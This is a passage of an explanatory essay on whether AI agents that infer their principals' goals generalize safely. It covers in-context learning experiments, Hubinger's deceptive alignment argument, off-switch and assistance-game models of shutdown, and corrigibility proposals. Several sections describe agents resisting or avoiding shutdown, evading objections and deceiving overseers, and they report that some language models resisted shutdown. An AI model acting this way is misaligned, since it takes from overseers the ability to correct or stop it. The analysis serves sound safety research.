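| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After an agent trains on the red cross, a black cross is already worth 2 to it because of its shape. The second stage therefore adds only another 2, divided between "black" and "cross". An agent that goes through the same two stages in the opposite order ends up preferring black to red.

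The order in which an agent meets different principals may therefore matter. If it starts with reliable demonstrators, as the earlier discussion of the sphere-visiting agent suggested, some of its trust may survive later training with unreliable ones. But the analogy is loose, because the second stage of training on coloured shapes did not penalize agents for preferring their first target, whereas an agent that trusts a misleading demonstrator loses reward. The effects of order were also fairly small, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent with a single random seed.

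### Varying the task

The agents in all these experiments had fixed goals. An agent trained to infer goals gets a different goal in each episode, so we need to know how many goals it must train on before it can handle new ones. The clearest evidence comes from networks that learn simple mathematical rules in context.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each task had a hidden rule that multiplied each of eight numbers by its own fixed weight and added the results. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with a small random error, and had to predict each answer before seeing it. The hidden rule stands for the principal's goal θ, and the examples stand for the principal's behaviour.

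During training, the rules came from a fixed list, whose length the researchers varied. A network can do well on these rules by memorizing the list and working out which listed rule best explains the examples, or by learning a general method for fitting a rule to any set of examples.

A smaller problem shows the difference. Suppose the list contains only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the network then meets a new rule, "multiply by 2.5". It sees four examples in which 1 becomes 2.5. The memorizing method adds up the squared errors, which are 4 × 1.5² = 9 for the first rule and 4 × 0.5² = 1 for the second. With the error variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, the odds in favour of "multiply by 3" are

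exp[(9 − 1)/(2 × 0.25)] = e¹⁶,

or about 9 million to 1. The general method, called ridge regression, estimates the multiplier as

(4 × 2.5)/(4 + 0.25) ≈ 2.35.

With more examples, the general method gets closer to 2.5, while the memorizing method puts more weight on 3. An assistant that memorizes would likewise treat each new person as the training partner they most resemble, and more evidence about the person would only make it more confident in that match.

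With up to about 64 rules on the list, the transformers behaved like the memorizing method, doing well on the listed rules and badly on new ones. As the list grew, they moved towards the general method. To locate the change, the researchers trained the networks for longer on lists of the same length. Extra training pushed the networks towards memorizing if the list was shorter than a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and towards the general method if it was longer. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules.

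This partly contradicts the theoretical case for variety, which relies on networks approximating the ideal learner for their training distribution. Here the ideal learner would memorize the listed rules, because no others occur in training. The networks handled new rules because they did not match the ideal learner. Raventós and colleagues suspect that some bias in the training process favours the general method.

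The threshold rose fairly slowly as the rules became more complicated. It was roughly 16,000 rules when each rule had 8 weights, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, although the number of meaningfully different rules grows exponentially with the number of weights. So the networks did not need to be trained on anything close to every combination of weights. If traits of principals work the same way, designers would not need to include every combination of traits either.

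### Does the general method last?

A general method is less reassuring if further training can undo it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in three settings, including a similar regression problem, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. With a moderate number of tasks, the transformers first learned the general method and then gradually switched to memorizing.

They explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A long list of tasks is complicated to store, so early in training the network learns the simpler general method. But memorizing the tasks predicts the training data slightly better, and this advantage adds up as training continues while the penalty for complexity stays the same, so the network eventually switches to memorizing. Doubling the number of tasks more than doubled the time before the switch.

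On this account, a network with a long list may look permanently general only because training stopped too soon. Raventós and colleagues had checked for this by training their smaller transformers four times as long, and the threshold did not move. They acknowledge that this rules out a quick reversal but not a very slow one.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Their transformers predicted sequences produced by Markov chains, which move between ten states with fixed probabilities. The researchers varied the number of chains and found evidence of two thresholds:

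- Below the first, the network memorizes the chains and never learns the best general method.
- Between the two, it learns the general method and later replaces it with memorizing.
- Above the second, Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last indefinitely.

Between the thresholds, the general method lasts longer as the number of chains, K, approaches the second threshold, K₂. Its lifetime is roughly proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ makes it last about four times as long. The claim about what happens above K₂ remains a hypothesis because nobody can train a network forever, but this pattern supports it.

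The first threshold seems to depend on which of two circuits forms sooner during training, and the second on how much the network can store. Above the second, it can't reliably store and retrieve the individual chains. If so, a network with more capacity may need more variety before it stops memorizing. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that adding or widening layers raised the threshold of their smaller transformer, though extra width made no difference to the larger one. Variety that is enough for a small assistant might therefore be too little for a larger one.

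The number of tasks needed also depends heavily on the problem. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows training in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With 10 tasks, the model memorized its training examples almost perfectly and got worse on new tasks, but with 100 it kept improving on new tasks. A hundred tasks would have been far too few for the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained.

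All these results concern new tasks of a familiar kind. In the regression experiments, the new rules came from the same distribution as the listed ones, and the examples were equally noisy for every rule. As in the tests with new simulated pedestrians, only p(θ) varied, while P(h|θ) stayed the same.

### Varying the demonstrator

Demonstrators have varied much less than worlds or tasks. In *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), agents played a simpler, two-dimensional game similar to the sphere game. They had to visit three tiles repeatedly in a hidden order, and they lost 1.5 points for each wrong tile. Two expert players were present during training. Agents that were also trained to predict what they would see next learned to use the experts. Many outscored the experts because they waited while the experts lost points finding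 the right order, and then followed them.

Ndousse and colleagues later moved the agents to a maze with new experts and added two players that moved at random. The agents still did better than the comparison agents. This is mildly encouraging, because they had mostly trained with experts. But a player that moves at random is easy to tell from one that heads for a goal. An anti-expert may be harder to tell from an expert, because it also heads somewhere.

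The training game also made experts easy to recognize. Players turned from red to blue as they earned points, and went back to red after a mistake. An agent could therefore have learned to follow blue players without judging their behaviour. Colour would then be another proxy, and it would fail with anyone whose colour did not reflect their skill. Ndousse and colleagues leave it to future work to remove the colours and add experts whose goals differ from the agent's.

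They also trained agents with less skilled experts. These agents still beat agents trained alone, but only one run in five outperformed its own experts, whereas most runs with near-perfect experts did. Unreliable demonstrators seem to have made it harder to learn from others in this game, and the experiments didn't test whether such demonstrators also made the agents more discerning.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, deliberately varied the demonstrators' reliability to train agents that learn from a predecessor and then improve on what it did. During training, each agent could watch a demonstrator that had access to hidden information about the task. The researchers corrupted some of this information, so the demonstrator sometimes headed purposefully for the wrong thing. They also showed the demonstrator less and less often during each episode, so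 that the agent had to manage alone by the end.

After training, with all weights fixed, each new generation of agents watched the best agent from the previous one. In a game about discovering a hidden sequence of digits, the generations improved less if the training demonstrators had been too accurate. Cook and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, meaning that the agents had learned to copy but not to explore. If the demonstrators had been too random, the agents didn't learn to use them at all. Demonstrators between these extremes worked best.

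The best level of demonstrator accuracy also depended on the game. In a grid world where agents had to find goals in the right order, the demonstrators that worked best were more accurate, though still imperfect. Cook and colleagues think this is because the agent first had to find the demonstrator and follow it, which is a harder skill to learn. Even then, agents usually did slightly worse in the last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely on their own.

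These results are the closest to what Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed, which was to train their sphere-visiting agent with unreliable experts. The results show that some unreliability in training can make an agent less dependent on others. But each training run used a single level of noise, so an agent could do well by learning how far to trust demonstrators in general. To learn which demonstrators to trust, it would need to encounter good and bad ones in the same run. The researchers also selected the best agent of each generation for the next generation to watch, so agents in the main experiments did not have to choose a demonstrator themselves.

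*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) considers a mixture of demonstrators, including random, irrelevant and misleading ones. The agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, and it sees what the demonstrators choose but not what they earn. It judges each demonstrator by how consistent their choices are and how well those choices agree with what the agent has learned from its own rewards. A random demonstrator fails on consistency, while a consistently wrong one passes but should fail on agreement once the agent has enough experience.

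Mirzaei and colleagues prove that their agent's choices converge to the best option. In their experiments, the agent learned faster by watching other players, even when none of the useful ones was an expert. Their work shows that an agent can tell good demonstrators from bad ones by combining observation with its own rewards. However, the researchers wrote the method for doing this by hand, so the work does not show that training on varied demonstrators would teach it to a network.

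### What this suggests about principals

The experiments with worlds suggest that a distinction between principals might have to matter in somewhere between 1% and 10% of training episodes before an agent reliably learns it through ordinary training. That would limit how many distinctions designers can cover. If each distinction needed 10% of the episodes, and each episode tested only one, ten distinctions would take up all the episodes. Designers could cover more by testing several distinctions in each episode, or by using an adversary that finds the rare cases, if it can estimate regret well.

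The experiments with tasks suggest that an agent may also need to meet thousands of different principals before it stops matching new ones to those it remembers. A program can easily generate that many simulated people, but recordings of real people are harder to get. The imitation models in the Minecraft study came from recordings of five people. Even thousands of principals, if they differ only in what they want, would teach an agent very little about people who pursue their goals in unfamiliar ways.

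None of these studies measures how many kinds of principal are enough. The Minecraft game would be a good place to measure this, because the researchers know which house each builder wants and already have models of human builders to start from. A new study could generate thousands of builders who differ in speed, carelessness, the order in which they work and how much they try to signal their plans, then train separate assistants with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 builders, keeping the houses and the total amount of training the same.

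The most informative test would hold back from training a whole kind of builder, such as those who signal, as well as some individuals of each familiar kind. Another assistant, trained with the held-back kind, would show how well an assistant could do with them. The researchers should use several random seeds and network sizes, and keep training long after performance levels off, in case the assistants go back to memorizing. If more variety helped only with new individuals of familiar kinds, the assistants would have learned only the kinds of builder they trained with. If it also helped with the held-back kind, and the improvement lasted, that would be the first direct evidence that variety among principals can produce an inference rule that works for kinds not seen in training.

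## Is the problem easier to solve at the higher level?

Even if the critics are right that training on many hidden goals leaves an agent with an inference rule that may itself be a proxy, moving the problem from the goal to the inference rule could still help if a roughly right rule is easier to learn, test or repair than a roughly right goal. Some researchers think it is easier, while others think the advantage disappears in the cases where it would matter most.

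### Is a pointer simpler than what it points to?

An agent can store a full account of what its principal wants, or it can store a pointer, which is an instruction to find out what the principal wants and pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the pointer may have a shorter description, because the agent can learn the details from its surroundings each time it runs. An agent that stores the full account has to carry all the details in its weights.

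Length matters if training reaches short descriptions more easily, as it does in a simple model that Hubinger and colleagues consider. In that model, to be sure of getting the intended objective, designers need a training situation that penalizes each shorter rival. There are 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits, so an objective of 10 bits has about 1,000 shorter rivals, and one of 30 bits has about a billion. Nobody knows how long a pointer or a human goal would be inside a network, but if the pointer were even 20 bits shorter, designers would have about a millionth as many rivals to rule out.

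The pointer is short only because the network's model of the world holds everything else. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes how training might produce this. The network first learns rough proxies along with facts about the world, and the facts bring most of the early improvement. Eventually its model of the world contains better information about what training rewards than its proxies do, and replacing the proxies with a pointer to that information raises the score. Hubinger finds this more plausible than a network that perfects a stored goal first. But he expects the path to be long, because a pointer to the wrong person needs many small corrections, each adding less reward than the one before.

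The simplicity argument also helps agents with the wrong goals. A deceptively aligned agent learns the training objective from its surroundings too, so Hubinger and colleagues give it the same advantage of a shorter description. The goal "what the principal will approve of" may take no longer to describe than "what the principal wants". *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that someone who knows a mentor's blind spots can avoid everything the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would object to on reflection.

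### Which concept comes first?

A network might form concepts such as tidiness, comfort or honesty before it forms the concept of what a person wants. If its goals settle around those earlier concepts, a simpler pointer to what the person wants may form too late to replace those goals. This worry assumes that training is highly path dependent. If training runs all converge on the simplest solution, the order in which concepts form makes no difference.

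Wheaton expects pre-training on text to teach a language model what people want before the model pursues goals of its own, and gives this as one reason to think deception unlikely. The same order would help a pointer, because the concept it needs would already be there when training starts to shape goals. It would not help an agent like the sphere-visiting imitator, which learned about the world and its task at the same time. Learning the concept early makes a pointer possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

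### A principal who objects

Paul Christiano is optimistic because an agent that knows roughly what its overseer prefers also knows that the overseer would like that rough understanding to improve. The agent should therefore help with its own correction, and many slightly wrong starting points should lead to the same good result. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes this argument and disputes it.

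Suppose a robot is tidying a desk and starts to file the papers. The principal wants the papers left where they are, and objects. Filing is worth 1 if the principal wants it and −1 otherwise, and stopping is worth 0.

One robot has a stored goal of filing papers. By its own measure, filing earns 1 and stopping earns 0, so the principal's objection gives it no reason to stop. If it expects interference, it has a reason to file the papers before the principal comes in.

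Another robot infers goals with a slightly wrong rule. It starts with an 80% probability that the principal wants the papers filed, which is too high for this person. It assumes that people who want filing object by mistake 5% of the time, and that people who don't want it object 90% of the time. After one objection, the probability that the principal wants filing is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

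Filing is now worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, so the robot stops. If people who don't want filing really object only 60% of the time, an accurate robot would have put the chance that the person wants filing at 25% instead of 18%. It would also have stopped, so the error does no harm in this case.

Larger errors do matter. The table assumes that every objection is independent evidence. The robot in the third row learned from people who object almost as often when they want filing (45% of the time) as when they don't (50%).

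| What the robot learned | Probability of "file" at the start | After one objection | Objections needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong rule | 80% | 18% | 1 |
| Same rule, far too confident | 99.9% | 98% | 3 |
| Objections mean little | 80% | 78% | 14 |
| No other goal is possible | 100% | 100% | It never stops |
| Stored goal | – | – | It never stops |

The inference rule is easier to correct than the stored goal only if it allows for the possibility of other goals and treats an objection as evidence for them. Training has to teach both, and it failed to do so with the imitator that ignored its penalties, though the Minecraft assistant did respond to corrections. Designers could also train the robot with the stored goal to stop whenever someone objects, but it would have to learn that habit too, and its goal would still give it a reason to avoid hearing the objection.

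### One rule for a hundred tasks

A shared inference rule needs fewer tests than many separately stored goals. If the rule works for 300 randomly chosen principals with different goals, a developer can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such principals (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Getting the same confidence in each of 100 agents with stored goals would take 30,000 tests. Neither set covers kinds of people or situations that the developer never sampled.

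The drawback is that tasks sharing one rule can all fail together. Suppose each of 100 separate agents has a 1% chance of a serious fault. On average one will be faulty, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to be. If all 100 tasks instead depend on one rule with a 1% chance of a serious fault, the average is still one faulty task, but there is a 1% chance that all of them go wrong. A shared fault may be easier to notice, and one repair fixes it everywhere. This makes a shared rule a good choice for tidying desks, but a bad one where the first failure does permanent damage.

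### Why deference can fail in assistance games

Assistance games seemed to guarantee that an agent would accept correction. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains the argument with the off-switch game, a one-round assistance game from 2017:

1. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.
2. The action is worth u to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. Only the human knows u.
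3. A rational human allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative.
4. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than the robot could get by acting or switching itself off.

If u is 10 with 60% probability and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 2 on average and deferring is worth 6. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't.

Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability ε. Write p for the robot's probability that the action is good, and let the possible gain and loss both be 1. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − ε, so a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if

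ε < 1 − p.

The robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 60%, it defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at p = 99%, the human must err less than 1% of the time. The robot therefore defers less as it becomes more certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a related proof that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

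Rohin Shah sees nothing wrong with this if the robot's certainty is justified. A toddler may wish in a fit of anger that its parents were dead, and good parents don't comply. But p is the robot's own estimate, and the robot applies the same formula even when that estimate is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which a programming error can make the robot miscalculate the human's reward. The reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is known only to the human. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, the error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ.

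The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but its uncertainty no longer helps. It values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human recommends. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens in 10% × 50% = 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 in a game, so the average is negative however the human plays.

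Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, since the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. Carey tries several repairs:

- If the programmers force the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average.
- If the robot can avoid the place where it would receive the order, the faulty robot does so and the losses return.
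- If shutting down earns the robot a large reward, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and achieves nothing.
- If shutting down earns the robot exactly what it would have expected from carrying on, the result depends on trifles. A tiny cost for avoiding the button keeps the robot in line, and a tiny benefit makes it dangerous.

The theorems behind assistance games assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given what it has seen, so they don't cover the faulty robot. A wrong prior causes the same trouble as the wrong sign. Ryan Carey objects that people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions have failed. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, proves that an assistance-game agent obeys shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of these are that the human never makes an unnecessary request and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

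*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds milder failures after changing other assumptions. In a 100-round game, if the human responds to the first proposal with an order to shut down, the robot does better to do nothing for a round and then propose something else. Letting the human also reply "wait" restores obedience, because the human can then reject one action without ending the game. If asking takes up the human's time, the robot sometimes acts without asking. In most of these cases the disobedience isn't disastrous, because the robot pauses or becomes cautious and doesn't carry out the action the human rejected.

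A reader commenting on the same essay traces the deeper limit to the robot having a wrong model of the human. An irrational human causes little trouble if the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational. Assistance games let people correct the robot's beliefs about what they want, but not the inference rule that produces those beliefs.

Carey's robots have a written prior. In a trained network, the principals it was trained with play that role, so the network may give no weight to a kind of objection that none of them made. Designers can reward deference directly, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts Christiano's suggestion that this could plausibly make willingness to be corrected a stable trait. It adds that the outcome then depends on whether the trait carries over to new situations, which is again the question of goal misgeneralization.

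### Making correction the only goal

Max Harms proposes training AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and helps with it. In a series of essays that opens with *0. CAST*, Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only target. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to large general-purpose models, whose overriding aim would be to keep a designated principal able to understand, guide, change and stop them.

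Their examples show how this differs from ordinary helpfulness. An agent that finds the refrigerator open closes it, because spoilage can't be reversed, and then tells the principal in case the door was open for a reason. An agent told to throw away everything in the pantry fails the standard if it gives the good cans to a food bank. Donating them may be kind, but it serves some aim other than the principal's control.

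Harms wants corrigibility to be the only training target because most goals give an agent a reason to protect them. A model trained to be both ethical and corrigible might learn a flawed version of ethics and resist correction on ethical grounds. If training for corrigibility alone fell slightly short, Harms expects the result could be fixed, since a mostly corrigible agent would let its makers correct the remaining flaws. A corrigible agent would also obey a malicious principal, so Potham and Harms call for certification and audits of the people in charge.

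They propose training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters this way and checking whether the behaviour survives further training. In one test, the principal would tell the model how to treat other users and later give a conflicting order, to see whether the model follows the new one. When Harms spoke to Wilbin in October 2025, there had been essentially no experimental work on the proposal.

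*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the plan to building an ocean-going cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they see, but they never see how the ship handles a storm or ten years of wear. Developers likewise fix the faults that show up in tests, and then have no further faults to learn from. Training against a visible fault may also remove the symptom and leave the cause. Shipbuilders can make up for limited testing with a theory of waves and materials, but no comparable theory exists for how networks generalize.

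Harms has since accepted much of this criticism, crediting Jeremy Gillen, and has withdrawn a formula for corrigibility after finding that an agent maximizing it would have reason to ruin the world. One of the training methods that Potham and Harms propose needs a formula of that kind. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because it is simpler and a near miss is less likely to be fatal. But the withdrawn formula shows that people can get the higher-level target wrong too, and that the mistake may not be obvious.

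### Following instructions

In 2025, alignment researchers debated a more modest target: an AI that does what its principal tells it. The case for it is largely practical. Developers already train models to follow instructions, and they are likely to rely on this as models become more dangerous. An instruction is also much clearer evidence of what someone wants than seeing them walk towards a mug. The principal can tell the model to describe the likely results of a plan and wait for approval, which would catch many misunderstandings before they do harm.

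One argument against is that if training rewards a model for completing its latest instruction, a new instruction such as "stop" threatens the reward, so the model has a reason to avoid receiving one. There is some evidence of this. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in a 2026 paper, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), that unfinished tasks lead some leading language models to resist shutdown. However, a commenter on the essay *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argues that the theoretical problems hardly affect today's language-model agents, and that experiments that seem to show otherwise have other explanations.

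Developers could give the next instruction priority over the current one, but a model whose main goal is to receive instructions has a reason to stay switched on. The proposed answer ranks shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third. Today's models can handle ranked goals fairly well, though even supporters of this ranking find it clumsy.

Ranking instructions by their source also becomes harder when the principal is absent, dead or impersonated. Users still find ways to persuade language models to break their rules, and more emphasis on obedience could make that easier. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, so obedience would compete with those aims. Even a perfectly obedient model would carry out unwise instructions.

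### Goals that permit updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the opposite end. The method takes almost any goal and changes the reward so that the agent has no reason to resist a new one. In Hudson's example, an agent can do its task at once or first pay to unplug its off switch. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and rejecting updates to its goal.
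2. Estimate the long-run value of each action under the original goal, on the assumption that the agent rejects updates.
3. Pay the agent that value immediately, whether or not it rejects updates, and make it indifferent to all later rewards.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose the task is worth 10, unplugging costs 1, the bonus is 0.1 and the human is certain to ask the agent to stop.

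| Choice | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug first, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best to ignore the request under the original reward, but under the changed reward it does best to start the task and stop when asked. It has no reason to unplug anything, because it can reject updates without penalty, and no reason to reject them, because accepting gives slightly more reward.

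Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs just as well as before until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The claim about performance also assumes that the world treats the agent the same whichever goal it has. The agent doesn't need a correct model of people, because it uses the same estimate from step 2 whether it accepts or rejects the update. Even if that estimate is wrong, accepting still scores higher by the amount of the bonus. This is an advantage over the assistance game, where a wrong estimate was enough to make the agent stop deferring.

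Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent could disable tiles that sent shutdown signals, and was supposed to disable the unauthorized ones and leave the authorized ones working. Agents trained with the method usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, picking certain fruit caused an update to a new goal. The method again came closest to the intended behaviour, though giving agents a large reward for updates also worked well.

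A large network might still learn a different goal from the one Hudson designed, as Hubinger and colleagues warned about corrigible objectives in general. Hudson considers a version of this worry, that the method "just kicks the problem up a level", and replies that training can switch between several corrigible goals, so that a network that keeps pursuing any one of them loses reward. This makes the network less likely to learn the wrong goal but doesn't rule it out. An agent that accepts updates can also do lasting damage before one arrives, and its developers have to know what to change.

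### What the answer depends on

The answer depends largely on whether the agent's learned response to objections is broader than its learned model of people. A narrow response, such as stopping at the word "no", fails when a principal silently puts the papers back on the desk. A broad response would let a principal correct misreadings that the designers never thought of, which would make the problem easier to solve at the higher level. Hudson's method tries to secure this by making it advantageous for the agent to accept correction whatever it believes. In assistance games, whether the agent accepts correction depends on its beliefs, which may themselves be wrong.

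The other premise is that people notice a mistake while they can still undo it. Someone whose papers are in the wrong drawer notices the same day, but a principal who can't follow an agent's plans may never object. A rule that responds perfectly to objections then protects them no better than a stored goal would. Simplicity matters less than either premise, because a short pointer to the wrong person is dangerous unless the principal can redirect it.
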